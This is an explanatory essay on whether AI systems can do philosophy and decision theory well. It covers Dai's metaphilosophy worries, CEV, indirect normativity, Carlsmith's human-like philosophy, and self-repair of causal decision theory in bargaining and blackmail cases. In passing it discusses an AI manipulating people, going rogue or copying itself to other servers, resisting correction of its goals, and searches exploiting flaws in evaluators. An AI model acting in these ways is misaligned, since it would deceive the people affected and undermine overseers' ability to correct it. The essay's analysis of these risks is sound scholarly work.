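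Evaluation seems the easiest of these to learn. Developers could collect people's judgments of many arguments, train a model to predict the judgments, and search for the arguments that score best. Dai thinks there is some chance that this would work well. But a powerful search might find arguments that exploit the model's mistakes. Suppose the model wrongly rates one argument in a thousand as brilliant. A reader who meets fifty arguments a year will seldom come across one, but a billion candidates in a search would include about a million. Dai mentions guarding against such cases. Even if that worked, the search would still replace the human way of proposing arguments and omit the hidden state, which is his main worry. He doesn't see how anyone without a deeper understanding of philosophy could be confident that leaving these out won't lead to disaster, especially in the long run.

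He expects both to be very hard or impossible for machine learning to capture. There is too little training data for proposing arguments, and nobody can observe the hidden state. Without understanding the original, people also have no good way to check that a copy would eventually reach the same answers.

Dai wrote this before language models could write a passable philosophy essay. They can now propose plenty of arguments, so the shortage of data looks less serious, at least for arguments of ordinary quality. A model can also develop some internal state as it reasons. Checking is still difficult, because a model could argue for years just as a good philosopher would and then reach conclusions that the philosopher would never have accepted.

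A commenter on *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* suggested that researchers build better and better models of philosophical reasoning, and check them against one another and against human reasoning the models had not seen. If later models kept agreeing, people could take actions that most of the models considered acceptable. Dai replied that this check could easily miss whole classes of philosophical problems on which all the models might fail, because people had not yet realised that those problems exist. He considered the plan much riskier than properly understanding philosophy, or giving a protected group of human experts as long as they needed.

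### White boxes and black boxes

In *Three Approaches to "Friendliness"*, Dai had named the options available to someone building a Friendly AI:

| Approach | What the builders give the AI | Dai's worry |
|---|---|---|
| Normative AI | Solutions to all the philosophical problems | The builders must foresee every problem, and solve it |
| Black-box metaphilosophical AI | The minds of one or more human philosophers to use as a source of judgment | The builders don't understand what those minds are doing, so testing and debugging are hard |
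| White-box metaphilosophical AI | An explicit algorithm for doing philosophy | Nobody has such an algorithm or a clear idea of how to find one |

Only the white-box builders know what philosophy is well enough to program it. Dai acknowledged that a real design might mix the approaches. An AI trained on philosophers' writings would be close to a black box, because its builders would be copying a skill they could not explain.

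Dai thought the white-box approach might be the most promising. Few people had tried to solve metaphilosophy, so there was no strong evidence that it was beyond human ability. But he saw no progress and was not optimistic.

White-box builders accept most of Yudkowsky's 2012 argument. They would understand their program's method, so they would know why it should output the right answer. But they reject his premise that they could then probably find the answer themselves with little computing. Dai and Yudkowsky both distrust a philosophical program that nobody understands, so their positions are closer than Dai suggests in saying that *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* argues for the opposite of Yudkowsky's comment.

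One commenter on the 2013 post thought the closest thing to a white-box design in the literature was Yudkowsky's own idea of causal validity semantics, from *Creating Friendly AI*. Roughly, an AI with this design looks at what caused it to have each of its goals, and gives up a goal if the cause was a mistake, such as a programmer's slip. This is only one way to correct goals, and it falls far short of a general method for doing philosophy.

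Dai hopes for an understanding of philosophy at least as good as people's current understanding of mathematics and science. For science, an example is Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction. It considers every computer program that could have produced the data so far and halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length. No computer can carry out the method exactly, and Dai considers it incomplete, so he doesn't need a perfect theory of philosophy. But he thinks philosophy has nothing comparable to Solomonoff induction.

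Ruthenis offers a candidate for part of one. He thinks that the core of philosophical reasoning is finding the concepts that divide a subject into parts people can study separately. Take a spinning gear and think of it as many small patches. At first, measuring one patch says a lot about the others. Once someone knows what the gear is made of and how fast it turns, measuring one patch says almost nothing more about the rest. If L₁ to Lₙ are the patches and H is the information about material and speed, then approximately

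P(L₁, …, Lₙ | H) = P(L₁ | H) × … × P(Lₙ | H).

Ruthenis takes this idea from the researcher John Wentworth. On his account, philosophy is finding H when one has only the patches. Most other thinking, including much sophisticated engineering, uses an H that somebody has already found. Wentworth's hypothesis is that any efficient agent would arrive at roughly the same concepts whatever its goals. If so, an AI's concepts might match human ones without much help, and Ruthenis expects superhuman AIs to be philosophical. In 2013, Dai considered whether any superintelligence might naturally become philosophical, but saw no way to be confident of it in advance.

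The proposal is more precise than most descriptions of philosophy, but it isn't yet a program. Ruthenis suggests that people find good concepts partly by semi-random guessing and discarding, helped by shortcuts that he doesn't identify. It is also unclear how to choose the patches. His account suits chemistry better than decision theory. Chemists once explained burning as the release of a substance called phlogiston. The theory failed because phlogiston needed positive weight in some materials and negative weight in metals, which get heavier when they burn. No similar measurement shows that taking one box is rational.

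### How an AI could do philosophy badly

Dai considers bad philosophy by an AI a serious risk, but he worries less that it would settle on causal decision theory than that it would make a subtler mistake, such as simulating a bargaining partner for too long.

Suppose two AIs, Ada and Ben, must agree on how to divide $100 or get nothing. Ada can simulate Ben to see what he will accept. If Ben expects her to keep going until she knows his final position, he can gain by committing in advance to refuse anything less than $90. Ada will see this commitment in her simulation and take $10, because her only alternative is nothing. If Ben had expected her to stop early and make an offer without knowing his position, the commitment would not have influenced her offer and would only have risked leaving him with nothing. He might well have settled for $50, so Ada can lose $40 by simulating him for longer.

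This mistake would be hard to catch, because more thinking usually helps and Ada would seem to be doing everything right. She might later work out what went wrong, but that would not release Ben from his commitment. Similarly, an AI can replace a bad decision theory and still be stuck with the results of its earlier decisions.

Such mistakes could also happen early. Dai imagines an AI with good goals that has to decide quickly which alliances to join, how to bargain and whether to modify itself. It can't simply ask the people it serves, because they may be no better at philosophy than it is.

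The example is also a problem for Dai's advice to put superhuman computing into philosophy first. Part of the philosophy of bargaining is about how other agents would behave, and a very capable AI might study this by simulating them. It would need to know which thoughts to postpone before it had done the philosophy that explains why. Its builders would have to give it at least a rough rule for this, so even Dai's ideal of a seed AI that solves decision theory for itself seems to require some human work on decision theory first. Yudkowsky gave a similar reason in 2018 for studying LDT before building even a limited AI.

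### Is there a right way to do philosophy?

Moorhouse interviewed Dai for Forethought in 2026. They discussed whether people need to solve metaphilosophy before they can trust AIs to answer crucial questions about the long-run future, and whether the wisdom of leading AIs will inevitably lag dangerously behind their ability at coding, mathematics and science. They also discussed whether a good future requires people to converge on philosophical answers or well-designed institutions would be enough. This question matters more if there are no correct answers.

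One critic of *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy*, the commenter who stressed quick feedback from reality, thought this quite possible. He expected to clear up more of his own philosophical confusion by building a company than by thinking hard in isolation. He suspected that "metaphilosophy" might not refer to anything coherent. People might just be improvising from their prior beliefs and surroundings, in which case there would be no right way to do philosophy, just as he thought there were no right preferences. He still thought some philosophy was better than other philosophy, and compared it to methods for training neural networks, where none is best for every problem but some work better on the problems people care about. Another participant objected that nobody can say which problems people care about without already assuming some metaphilosophy.

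Dai agreed that the critic might be right and wished that more people would study the possibility. If the critic is right, Dai's case for a white-box AI would be weaker, because there would be no correct algorithm to discover. Yudkowsky's objection would also need restating. He asked how builders could know that a program will output the right answer, but they would instead have to ask whether it reasons in a way they endorse.

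A third commenter thought this made early human work more important. A capable AI might find the right way to do philosophy, if there is one, even if people had not. If there isn't, people have to decide which ways of reasoning they endorse before they hand over to smarter agents. The commenter doubted that mainstream work on making AIs do what people intend was addressing this. The critic called this "not an unreasonable position", but said the first priority was to gain more time.

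## Relying on human reasoning that nobody fully understands

People do philosophy without being able to explain how. An AI could use their reasoning as its standard even if its builders couldn't explain that reasoning, as long as they specified correctly which reasoning to use. Dai's black-box AI is one form of this plan. Yudkowsky worked on other forms for years before his 2012 objection. AI companies do something loosely similar when they train models on human writing and ratings.

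Researchers call the wider approach indirect normativity. The EA Forum's *Indirect normativity* defines it as specifying an AI's values by reference to something else, such as what a rational agent would value under idealised conditions, instead of listing them directly. The usual reason is that nobody could write the list. In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) surveyed evidence from psychology and neuroeconomics that human values are complex and difficult to specify. They recommended building on ideal preference theories, which tie value to what people would prefer under better conditions than their actual ones.

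### Goals that the AI expects to correct

At sixteen, Yudkowsky believed that creating a Friendly AI only required building a powerful self-improving process and letting it go. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), he calls this a huge philosophical blunder about how morality works, and says he didn't acknowledge it until he was twenty. He then asked what would happen if the programmers made a mistake on their first try. An AI with fixed goals would resist any attempt to change them, because the change would make things worse by its current goals. He therefore wanted goals that an AI would let people correct, and that would stay correctable as it rewrote itself.

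*Creating Friendly AI* (2001) was his first full attempt. The AI in that design treats its current goals as an approximation to something outside itself, and what its programmers tell it as evidence about that thing. If a programmer types "never lie to anyone", the AI becomes more confident that lying is bad. If it later learns that the programmer meant to type "never lie to users", it revises the goal. The programmers supply this structure and many examples of moral judgement. The AI has to work out the principles behind the judgements, and then which judgements were mistakes.

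A typing error is clearly a mistake, but other cases are harder to judge. A programmer might believe that breaking promises is wrong because her parents punished her for it. The AI could regard the punishment as a distorting influence, or as the way she learned a moral truth. The design helps only if the AI can tell which causes of a belief discredit it, and philosophers disagree about that.

### What people would want if they knew more

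CEV moves the standard from what programmers say to what people in general would conclude. Yudkowsky explains the idea with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. Fred asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. In a sense, Fred wants box B, because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was. Yudkowsky calls this Fred's volition, as opposed to his decision.

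Knowing one more fact is the simplest kind of extrapolation. The AI also has to work out what people would want if they thought faster, were more the people they wished they were, and had "grown up farther together". For instance, suppose Fred decides to murder Steve and says it is to protect others, but he actually hates Steve. If Fred believes that hatred never justifies killing, and would be horrified by the plan if he hated Steve less, Yudkowsky would say that Fred's volition does not include the murder.

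The AI does this for everyone and acts where the results agree strongly enough. It should need much less agreement to prevent something than to bring something about. If the results are too unpredictable or contradictory, a young AI should leave the question open and call a programmer, or shut down, rather than guess.

The programmers therefore have to specify whose minds the AI starts from, what counts as improving them, and how it combines the results. Yudkowsky calls this specification the initial dynamic. It may replace itself, because the AI would ask the extrapolated people what the code of a Friendly AI should look like, and they might ask for something quite different from CEV.

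He left nearly all of the ethics to the process. He wrote that he could not say what the right answer was, and that in practice he kept "chipping away at the question, waiting to be struck by a good idea". He intended CEV to extrapolate this effort. He also admitted that he did not know all the forces that moved him or what arguments might persuade him, so he was proposing to rely on a process he could not fully describe.

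### Whether CEV breaks Yudkowsky's own rule

On one reading, CEV is what Yudkowsky objected to in 2012. The question of what people should value is an open philosophical problem, and the programmers cannot solve it, so they write a program to compute the answer. He even says he could not have predicted the solutions to the parts he had already worked on, or what kind of solutions they would be.

On another reading there is no conflict, because CEV replaces the philosophical question of what is right with the factual question of what certain people would conclude if they knew more and thought for longer in a specified way. There is no agreed method for answering the first question, but the answer to the second depends on how those people's brains work. Like the best move in chess, that answer might be extremely hard to calculate, but the question is still factual. If the right answer simply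 is the one those people would reach, the builders know why their program should output it.

On this reading, human reflection defines the AI's values, but the AI needs a working decision theory from the start. While carrying out the extrapolation, it must constantly make choices and cannot wait for the extrapolated people to tell it how. For example, it must decide whether to spend the next hour modelling people or securing its own hardware, and whether to give in to someone who threatens to interrupt it.

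The 2004 essay directly supports much of this. Yudkowsky says that he does not know the whole answer to "What should I care about?" but that he understands the nature of the question and no longer finds it mysterious. He proposes to take the reply he would give after extrapolation "and call it the right answer". He also writes that "One cannot bootstrap from a vacuum", and explains that the initial dynamic must be well defined in an engineering sense and already good enough to answer extremely complex questions. He is discussing how to find out what humanity wants, so applying the remark to decision theory is an inference, though a natural one. The reading on which he contradicts himself comes from comparing the 2012 comment with the plan, not from any such statement.

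The consistent reading is more plausible, but it depends on a disputed view of ethics. Someone who thinks that moral truths don't depend on what people would conclude will see CEV as a program of unknown reliability. Yudkowsky answered that if a moral argument is so compelling that any open-minded person must accept it, the extrapolated people will accept it too. This answer works if the extrapolation makes people more open-minded, not just more confident.

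The builders also have to do some philosophy to define what counts as improving a mind. Suppose that Fred wishes he were more devout, but would lose his faith if he knew more history. If the AI makes him more devout first, he may refuse to look at the historical evidence, but if it teaches him history first, he will no longer want to be devout. Both orders are reasonable interpretations of "knew more and were more the person he wished he were", and no fact about Fred's brain determines which one the builders should use.

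*On the limits of idealized values* names three problems for views of this kind: circularity, indeterminacy and "passivity". Fred's case shows indeterminacy. It also becomes circular if the programmers ask which order an idealised Fred would prefer, because they need to choose an order to produce him. Passivity is the mistake of waiting for an idealised self to reveal one's values when one may have to choose them. The essay concludes that people can decide how much authority to give an idealised self's verdicts, but that idealisation is ill-suited to be the privileged standard some hope for.

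Yudkowsky saw part of this problem. He acknowledged that different satisfactory starting definitions might lead to different stable endpoints, and did not much mind as long as each was a nice place to live. That is fair if they all are, but judging whether they are already takes some ethical judgement.

He planned to use safeguards in addition to the definition. His safety rule was to trust nothing until he saw that it worked better than he did. He considered a Last Judge, a broad-minded person who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. But he thought even a very good future would contain things that would horrify people today, as the year 2000 would have horrified many Americans in 1800, so the Last Judge might veto a good outcome. The Last Judge might also approve a bad one, for different reasons. *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search* warns that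 a world optimised for seeming good to a judge may be terrible in every other respect.

### One person, unlimited time

In *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano tried to make this kind of definition precise enough to write as mathematics. He thought the result was the first precisely specified goal that would not obviously have terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without caveats, though he did not think he had an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI.

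The definition starts from an emulation, a detailed model of a particular person's mind. It puts the emulation in a hypothetical environment with very powerful computing resources, where the person can think for as long as they like. Whatever values they eventually settle on become the AI's goal. The builders specify the person, the environment and how to read off the answer. They leave all the ethics to the person, along with any philosophy needed to do ethics well. This was attractive because people facing a possible catastrophe could concentrate on avoiding it and leave the philosophy to someone with more time.

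The AI only has to estimate how the person's deliberation would end. It can do this without anyone running the deliberation, just as one can be sure that a long sum comes to more than a million without finishing it. Even a fairly crude AI could be confident that the person would not choose a world covered in paperclips.

This proposal specifies what the AI is supposed to predict more clearly than CEV does, which makes it easier to see what could go wrong. A person who thinks alone for an enormous time might become obsessed with a bad idea, or lose interest in the question. Even if each century of thought had only a 1% chance of sending the person permanently astray, they would have only about a 37% chance of still being sound after 10,000 years.

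A protected group of philosophers, whether simulated or living, would avoid some of these problems. Its members could criticise one another, take breaks, and work at a human pace for as long as necessary. But somebody has to choose the members and the rules of discussion. Voting may suppress a correct minority, and requiring unanimity gives the most stubborn member a lot of influence. Agreement among the members would also be no better a sign of success than agreement among Porter's simulated researchers.

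### Can the AI take its decision theory from people too?

If human reflection can define an AI's values, it might also be able to define its decision theory. In Arbital's *Indirect decision theory*, Christiano argues that builders can probably delegate both. He starts with the usual way of defining values indirectly:

U(w) = how good I would judge the world w to be, after an idealised process of reflection.

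An AI with these values should choose the action a that maximizes the expected value E[U(w) | do(a)]. The term "do(a)" means that the AI supposes it takes action a. Decision theories disagree about what it should hold fixed when it supposes this, and the question is unsolved. In Newcomb's problem, a CDT agent holds the contents of the boxes fixed and an LDT agent does not, so two AIs with the same U can make opposite choices.

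Christiano's alternative is to have the idealised person judge actions instead of worlds:

U′(a) = how good I would judge the action a to be, after an idealised process of reflection.

The AI now picks the action with the highest E[U′(a)]. The person doing the reflecting has to work out which decision theory is correct, and the AI predicts that person's verdict. Until it can predict the verdict well, it acts under uncertainty about it.

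Suppose the AI faces Newcomb's problem and thinks there is a probability q that the person would side with the one-boxers. If so, the person would score taking one box at 990,000 and taking both at 11,000. If not, the person would side with CDT and score taking both boxes 1,000 higher than taking one. The AI expects taking one box to score better if 979,000 × q is greater than 1,000 × (1 − q), which holds when q is above about 0.1%. So it takes one box even if it is 99% sure that the person would prefer CDT.

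Perhaps that is sensible, since the AI risks little to gain a lot. But the calculation assumes that a point awarded under one theory is worth the same as a point awarded under another, and a defender of CDT could reasonably question that. The AI needs some way to compare points across theories before the idealised person has provided one, so its starting design must still include some philosophy, even with delegation.

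Christiano discusses two other worries. The first is that the person would have to foresee every consequence of an action to judge it. He replies that the person only needs to be as wise as the AI, because consequences the AI can't anticipate won't affect its choice. The second, which he takes more seriously, is that a real AI will not simply calculate a score for each action. It must decide what to think about, and its designers may need a principle such as "maximise expected utility" to organise its many parts. It isn't clear that U′ could serve as that principle. He considers this the best current reason to study decision theory, although he thinks the case is weaker than people often assume.

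The philosopher Nick Bostrom considered a similar plan in *Superintelligence* (2014). Builders could tell an AI to use whichever decision theory they would have chosen after long reflection. He noted that the AI would need an interim theory while it worked out which one that was. It might use a mixture of the candidates, weighted by how likely each seemed, but nobody knew how to do this in general. The AI might also do something irreversible in the meantime, such as permanently rewriting itself to follow a flawed theory. Bostrom therefore suggested starting it with a deliberately simple decision theory that ignores exotic considerations, and replacing this with the one the builders would have chosen once certain conditions were met.

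He also asked whether builders could indirectly specify an AI's epistemology, its way of forming beliefs. This is harder in one respect, because an AI that updates by Bayes' rule can never come to believe a hypothesis that it initially gave zero probability. The rule multiplies the initial probability by a factor that depends on the evidence, so zero stays zero whatever the AI observes. An AI that began by giving no probability to an infinite universe would never believe in one, even if every idealised philosopher did. It could predict their arguments perfectly and still regard them as mistaken. Bostrom did not think the starting point had to be perfect, because he expected a superintelligence with sound fundamentals to repair its remaining flaws gradually.

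In Arbital's *Approval directed agents*, Christiano also notes that an AI may be unable to undo a bad choice of decision theory. He would start with a simple AI that does what a simple overseer approves of, then make both more capable together. The AI would not be permanently committed to any decision theory, as long as each overseer could recognise a real improvement.

### Training changes what builders specify

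All these proposals define a target in words or symbols, and then require an AI that aims at it. In machine learning, by contrast, developers train a network with billions of adjustable numbers to predict human text. After each batch of examples, an algorithm changes the numbers slightly to improve the predictions. Later the developers adjust the numbers again to favour answers that people or other models rate highly. Nobody wrote the resulting procedure, and nobody can work out what it is by inspecting the numbers.

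The builders still specify the examples and the ratings, but they never have to state whose reasoning the AI should extrapolate or what counts as improving that reasoning. They avoid the arguments about Fred's devotion by leaving training to settle them in some way the builders don't see.

Yudkowsky partly anticipated this in 2004. He said programmers would have to teach an AI to extrapolate volition, because writing the task as an ordinary program was hopeless. But his list of easy ways to wipe out humanity included finding AI designs that work, "not necessarily understanding why", and combining them into something that improves itself.

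Different procedures can fit the same examples. An AI might be trained on 10,000 human decisions about insurance, careers and investments. CDT and LDT give the same advice in nearly all such cases, since nobody involved is predicting the chooser's decision procedure or running a copy of it. Even if the AI matched the human choices perfectly, it might have learned either theory, or a rule that agrees with both in these cases but behaves bizarrely when it meets a copy of itself. More examples of the same kind would not help. Developers could add cases involving copies, but they would then have to decide which answers to reward, which means doing the decision theory themselves.

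Training also doesn't avoid the older problems with idealisation. Petersen (2020), in *Machines learning values*, points out that it is unclear how any system could learn its final values, because it seems to need a further standard for judging one supposedly final value against another. It is also unclear how anyone could tell what a system values from its physical or computational structure.

### Human-like philosophy

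Joe Carlsmith, in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (January 2026), treats these unfamiliar cases as the main reason philosophy matters for AI. Carlsmith is a philosopher at the AI company Anthropic, though he was writing only for himself. He sees much of philosophy as extending concepts to cases unlike the ones people learned them from. For example, a philosopher might propose that knowledge is justified true belief. Someone who reads the time from a stopped clock that happens to be right has a justified true belief, but most people hesitate to call it knowledge. The philosopher can revise the definition or decide that the intuition is wrong, and goes back and forth until the two fit together reasonably well.

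AIs will have to do a lot of philosophy because they will face choices that no human has faced. Carlsmith wants them to do it in the way that people would endorse on reflection, which he calls human-like philosophy. He avoids calling it "correct" philosophy because some questions may have no objectively correct answer. For example, people might extend their moral views to medical experiments on pigs in several ways, and care a great deal about which one they choose, even if none is objectively correct. An AI would then have to learn the human way of answering such questions, as a child learns a culture, because it could not count on discovering it independently, as any intelligent species would presumably discover arithmetic.

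Carlsmith distinguishes an AI's capability to do human-like philosophy well from its disposition to actually reason that way when it matters. For example, a superintelligence would know very well how people would extend the concept of honesty to a strange new case, but might act on some other concept. He worries more about disposition because he expects sufficiently advanced AIs to have the capability by default, although people might need it before it arrives.

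The division helps to separate two meanings of "the AI understands our philosophy", which are that the AI can predict our verdicts and that it would act on them. A historian can explain exactly what a medieval court would have decided without wanting to decide cases that way. Builders who test only whether an AI can predict a philosopher's verdict learn about its capability but little about which verdict it would act on.

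Carlsmith sets a lower standard for success than Yudkowsky did in 2004. He thinks people need AIs that follow instructions, don't go rogue, and help civilisation handle later problems, rather than an AI they would trust to improve itself without limit and then run the universe. An AI doesn't need subtle philosophy to see that it shouldn't kill everyone or copy itself to another company's servers. Its concept of honesty can even be slightly inhuman, as long as it leads to honest behaviour in the cases that arise.

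Carlsmith makes an exception for manipulation. An AI that can predict how a person will respond to every possible phrasing still has to choose one. Obvious brainwashing is easy to rule out, but people have no settled view on how much emotional rhetoric, for example, is acceptable. The AI often can't settle this by asking, because the situation may be too complicated to explain or there may be no time. It may also know that one wording would get a yes and another a no, so choosing how to ask raises the same question. Carlsmith thinks it would be an existential catastrophe if AIs systematically manipulated people, and that this problem may arrive before AIs are good enough to help solve it.

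### If philosophy is an ordinary science

One argument for expecting the capability by default draws on the philosopher Timothy Williamson. *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct* (April 2026) summarises his view that philosophy is a science, though like mathematics not a natural one, and that it differs from the other sciences no more than they differ from each other. In his view, philosophers seek knowledge of their subject as kidney specialists do of theirs, and they make progress through the small contributions of thousands of people rather than through visionary leaps.

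If philosophy has no special method, AIs that can automate the natural and formal sciences should be able to automate philosophy as well. If progress in philosophy is incremental, developers can also run many copies of an AI at once on small parts of a problem.

The post's author thinks Dai's opposing view is more likely to be right. Dai wrote in 2023 that people understand science much better than philosophy, so it would be suspicious if the same AI methods happened to suit both.

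Even if Williamson is right, the conclusion depends on how many sciences the AIs have automated. On his view the sciences differ a lot from one another, so an AI might be superb at mathematics and mediocre at field biology, or superb at both and mediocre at philosophy. The similarity that matters most for training is whether developers can tell good work from bad, and a shared method doesn't guarantee that they can. The argument is also only about capability, so it gives no reassurance about the AIs' dispositions.

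### Dai's reply to Carlsmith

Carlsmith proposes training AIs on excellent examples of philosophical reasoning, especially by people facing new cases in practice, and having the best human judges evaluate the AIs' output. Developers would also study how the AIs extend concepts when given a chance to reflect, and would use AIs to help with all of this. He concedes that philosophy may be harder to train than forecasting or political analysis. Forecasters can eventually check their predictions against events, but moral philosophers can at most learn what other people came to believe.

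Dai argues in a reply beneath the essay that it understates the difficulty. He says that human feedback is slow and expensive, and that it isn't clear the feedback rests on anything trustworthy. He doubts that current methods of using AI to help supervise AI will work well for philosophy. He also repeats his earlier warnings that a superhuman search could exploit human evaluations, and that an AI might seem competent without having learned some important part of human philosophy. The 10,000 insurance and career decisions illustrate that danger in a simple form.

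Dai's last objection is that a faithful copy of human reasoning would be full of mistakes. If ten schools of thought give incompatible answers to a question, at least nine of them are wrong, or else the question has no single answer. Dai finds it unacceptable to train an AI on one tradition, which would impose that tradition on everyone else without their consent, or on all of them, which would reproduce the disagreement or produce a compromise that nobody chose.

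Carlsmith had partly anticipated this. He compares "whose version of philosophy?" to the question of whom an AI should be aligned to, and takes no strong stand on either. That is reasonable in an essay about how to steer an AI in a given direction, but it leaves Dai's problem unsolved. CEV at least included an answer, that people who knew more and had grown up together would outgrow many of their errors and some of their disagreements. A trained model has no such process unless it has learned to reflect in that way, and its builders may not know whether it has.

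The two also differ over timing. Carlsmith would first build AIs that are safe enough for less delicate work, and later use them to improve AI philosophy. Dai worries about a period in which AIs are better than people at most things but still bad at philosophy, because by then it would seem too late to stop. He later added that stopping would still be possible, but only if the AIs themselves realised both that they were bad at philosophy and that this was a reason to pause. He expects them to lack that insight by default too, though he thinks it may be somewhat easier to teach than philosophy.

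## Would a self-improving AI repair its own decision theory?

An AI might learn of its philosophical mistakes from the harm they do to its goals. Decision theory is a promising case because a bad theory can lose an agent money, which gives an agent that wants money a reason to notice. If that is enough for an AI to repair its decision theory, Dai's worry about AIs that don't realise they are bad at philosophy would matter less for decision theory, and builders could start a seed AI with almost any theory.

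### The case for self-repair

Tyre's question assumes something like the following argument. An agent uses a decision theory to get what it wants. A capable agent can foresee situations in which a different decision theory would serve it better than its own, and a seed AI can rewrite itself before those situations arise. It switches to the better theory, looks for further weaknesses, and switches again until it has a theory it can't improve on, whichever theory it started with.

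A self-improving AI that uses causal decision theory (CDT) seems likely to repair it, because CDT does not recommend its own continued use. Suppose a CDT agent learns on Monday that a Newcomb predictor will examine it on Tuesday. If it rewrites itself on Monday to take one box, it will cause the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the opaque box. If it stays as it is, it will get $1,000. CDT therefore recommends the rewrite, and the agent can work this out without reading any philosophy.

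A CDT agent can have a reason to restrict its own later choices even after the predictor has made its prediction. *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)* discusses Newcomb Insurance, a case from the philosopher Arif Ahmed. The transparent box is empty, and the opaque box holds $100 if the predictor expected the agent to take only that box. After choosing, but before seeing what is inside, the agent must bet on whether the predictor was right. A bet that the predictor was right wins $25 if it was. Suppose that this bet loses $75 if the predictor was wrong, and that the opposite bet wins $75 if the predictor was wrong and loses $25 if it was right.

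A CDT agent that is nearly sure the box is empty will take both boxes and then bet that the predictor was right. It gets $25 either way, because it wins $25 on the bet if the box is empty and loses $75 on the bet if the box holds $100. If it had taken one box and bet that the predictor was wrong, it would have got $75 either way, because it would have lost $25 on the bet if the box held $100 and won $75 if the box was empty. The agent can work this out beforehand, so it would willingly commit to the second plan.

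The CDT agent improves on its own behaviour, which supports the optimistic argument, but it still doesn't choose the plan that usually leaves agents richest. An EDT agent would take one box, bet that the predictor was right, and expect nearly $125.

### Two predictors

A case with two predictors shows why. Suppose a CDT agent can rewrite itself at noon. That afternoon it will play Newcomb's problem, for the usual prizes, once against each of two perfect predictors, Early and Late. Late reads the agent's code after noon. Early read it that morning, worked out everything the agent would do, including any rewrite, and filled its opaque box accordingly.

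Let c be the amount in Early's opaque box, which is either $1,000,000 or nothing. At noon the agent could install any of four rules:

| Rule | What CDT calculates at noon | What an agent with this rule collects |
|---|---|---|
| One box with both predictors | $1,000,000 + c | $2,000,000 |
| One box with Late, both boxes with Early | $1,001,000 + c | $1,001,000 |
| Both boxes with Late, one box with Early | $1,000 + c | $1,001,000 |
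| Both boxes with both predictors | $2,000 + c | $2,000 |

The agent installs the second rule because becoming a one-boxer with Late causes Late to put in the million. Nothing the agent does at noon can change c, so it sees no reason to give up the extra $1,000 from Early. It ends the day with $1,001,000. A CDT agent that never rewrote itself would end with $2,000, but the agent still gets only about half of what it would have gotten by one-boxing both times.

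The agent can predict its own decision, so it may know that Early's box is empty. This makes no difference, because c appears in every row. The agent doesn't treat Early's prediction of what it will install as a reason to install one-boxing. An agent that did would have taken one box without a rewrite. CDT also ranks the second rule highest and the third lowest, although agents with those rules collect the same amount.

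The agent therefore judges each possible repair by the theory it is repairing. A defender of CDT would say this is no mistake, since by noon the agent could no longer affect Early's box. According to *On Functional Decision Theory*, supporters of functional decision theory instead judge whether a pattern of behaviour is rational by how much it benefits the agent. The example doesn't settle which standard is right, but the starting theory clearly matters, because an LDT agent facing the same two predictors would collect $2,000,000.

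Noon matters only because of what the rewrite can cause. If Early had kept the morning copy of the code and used it to fill its box at three o'clock, without checking whether the agent had changed, the agent would still treat c as beyond its influence.

### Son-of-CDT

The agent produced by the noon rewrite is neither a CDT agent nor an LDT agent. Yudkowsky and others call it Son-of-CDT. Arbital's *Son of CDT* introduces it as the agent a CDT agent would write if it expected the new agent to face Newcomb's problem. It acts as if it had made good commitments when it was created but, unlike an updateless agent, doesn't act as if it had also made commitments before then.

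Further self-improvement would not remove the difference, even if it made the agent more intelligent. At one o'clock Son-of-CDT can consider replacing itself with an LDT agent. It still treats the contents of Early's box as fixed, so it calculates that the change would cost it $1,000 and does not make it.

The loss depends on how many predictors made their predictions too early. With n predictors like Late and m like Early, Son-of-CDT collects $1,000,000 × n + $1,000 × m, which is $999,000 less than an LDT agent for each predictor like Early. An AI that rewrote itself within minutes of starting up might therefore lose very little. It would still do worse than an LDT agent with people who had seen its original code, and perhaps with superintelligences elsewhere in the universe that had reasoned about what kind of AI a civilisation like ours would build.

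People who have seen an AI's original code could be a practical problem even after the AI rewrites itself. In Retro Blackmail, a case devised by MIRI researchers, someone obtains an AI's original code, and the AI then has a chance to rewrite itself. The blackmailer can release a virus that will cost each of them $150 million unless the AI pays $100 million, but will release it only if confident that the AI will pay. A CDT agent assumes that rewriting itself can't affect a forecast based on its old code. Paying would save it $50 million if the virus came, so it leaves itself willing to pay. The blackmailer foresees this and releases the virus. An LDT agent would refuse to pay, and a blackmailer who foresaw the refusal wouldn't release the virus.

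### A rival that demands $9.99

In the 2018 Facebook exchange, Yudkowsky claimed that a CDT agent's descendants would also be exploitable. Cohen had estimated a chance of over 99% that an aligned superintelligence using CDT would produce an "existential win". He wanted researchers to move from decision theory to problems such as how to give an AI goals about the outside world rather than its own sensors.

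Yudkowsky answered with the ultimatum game. A proposer offers a responder some share of $10. If the responder accepts, they split the money that way, and if it refuses, neither gets anything. An LDT responder can predictably refuse any offer below $9.99. A CDT proposer treats this refusal as a fact about the world and offers $9.99, because keeping a cent is better than getting nothing.

*Ultimatum game*, a reference entry that uses whole dollars, describes a CDT proposer that simulates an LDT responder for every possible offer, finds that it must offer $9, and does so. In the entry, the LDT agent also gets $9 when the roles are reversed. It checks whether any action would get it $10, then whether any would get it $9, and proves that a CDT responder will accept the remaining dollar.

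Cohen asked whether the CDT agent could work all this out and replace itself with an agent that couldn't be exploited before a rival arrived, if no other advanced AI existed yet. Yudkowsky answered that it could not.

Suppose the CDT agent is choosing between two successors, a proud one that never gives up more than half and a meek one that gives up whatever it must. It expects the LDT rival to refuse less than $9.99 from any successor, so the proud one would get nothing and the meek one a cent. It therefore builds the meek one. The rival demanded $9.99 because it had already simulated this decision. An LDT builder would regard the rival's demand as depending on the builder's own decision. It would build the proud successor, and a rival that foresaw this would gain nothing by demanding $9.99. Yudkowsky concluded that CDT agents, and the agents they build, "lose all the precommitment wars".

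The two-predictor example is not enough to support this claim. Late responded to what the agent had become, so the agent had a reason to become something better. Yudkowsky's rival won't respond to the successor it actually meets. If it did, and simply took the best deal on offer, a CDT agent would see that building a proud successor causes fairer treatment and would build one. The successor inherits the weakness only when the rewrite has no causal effect on the rival's demand, just as it has none on the contents of Early's box.

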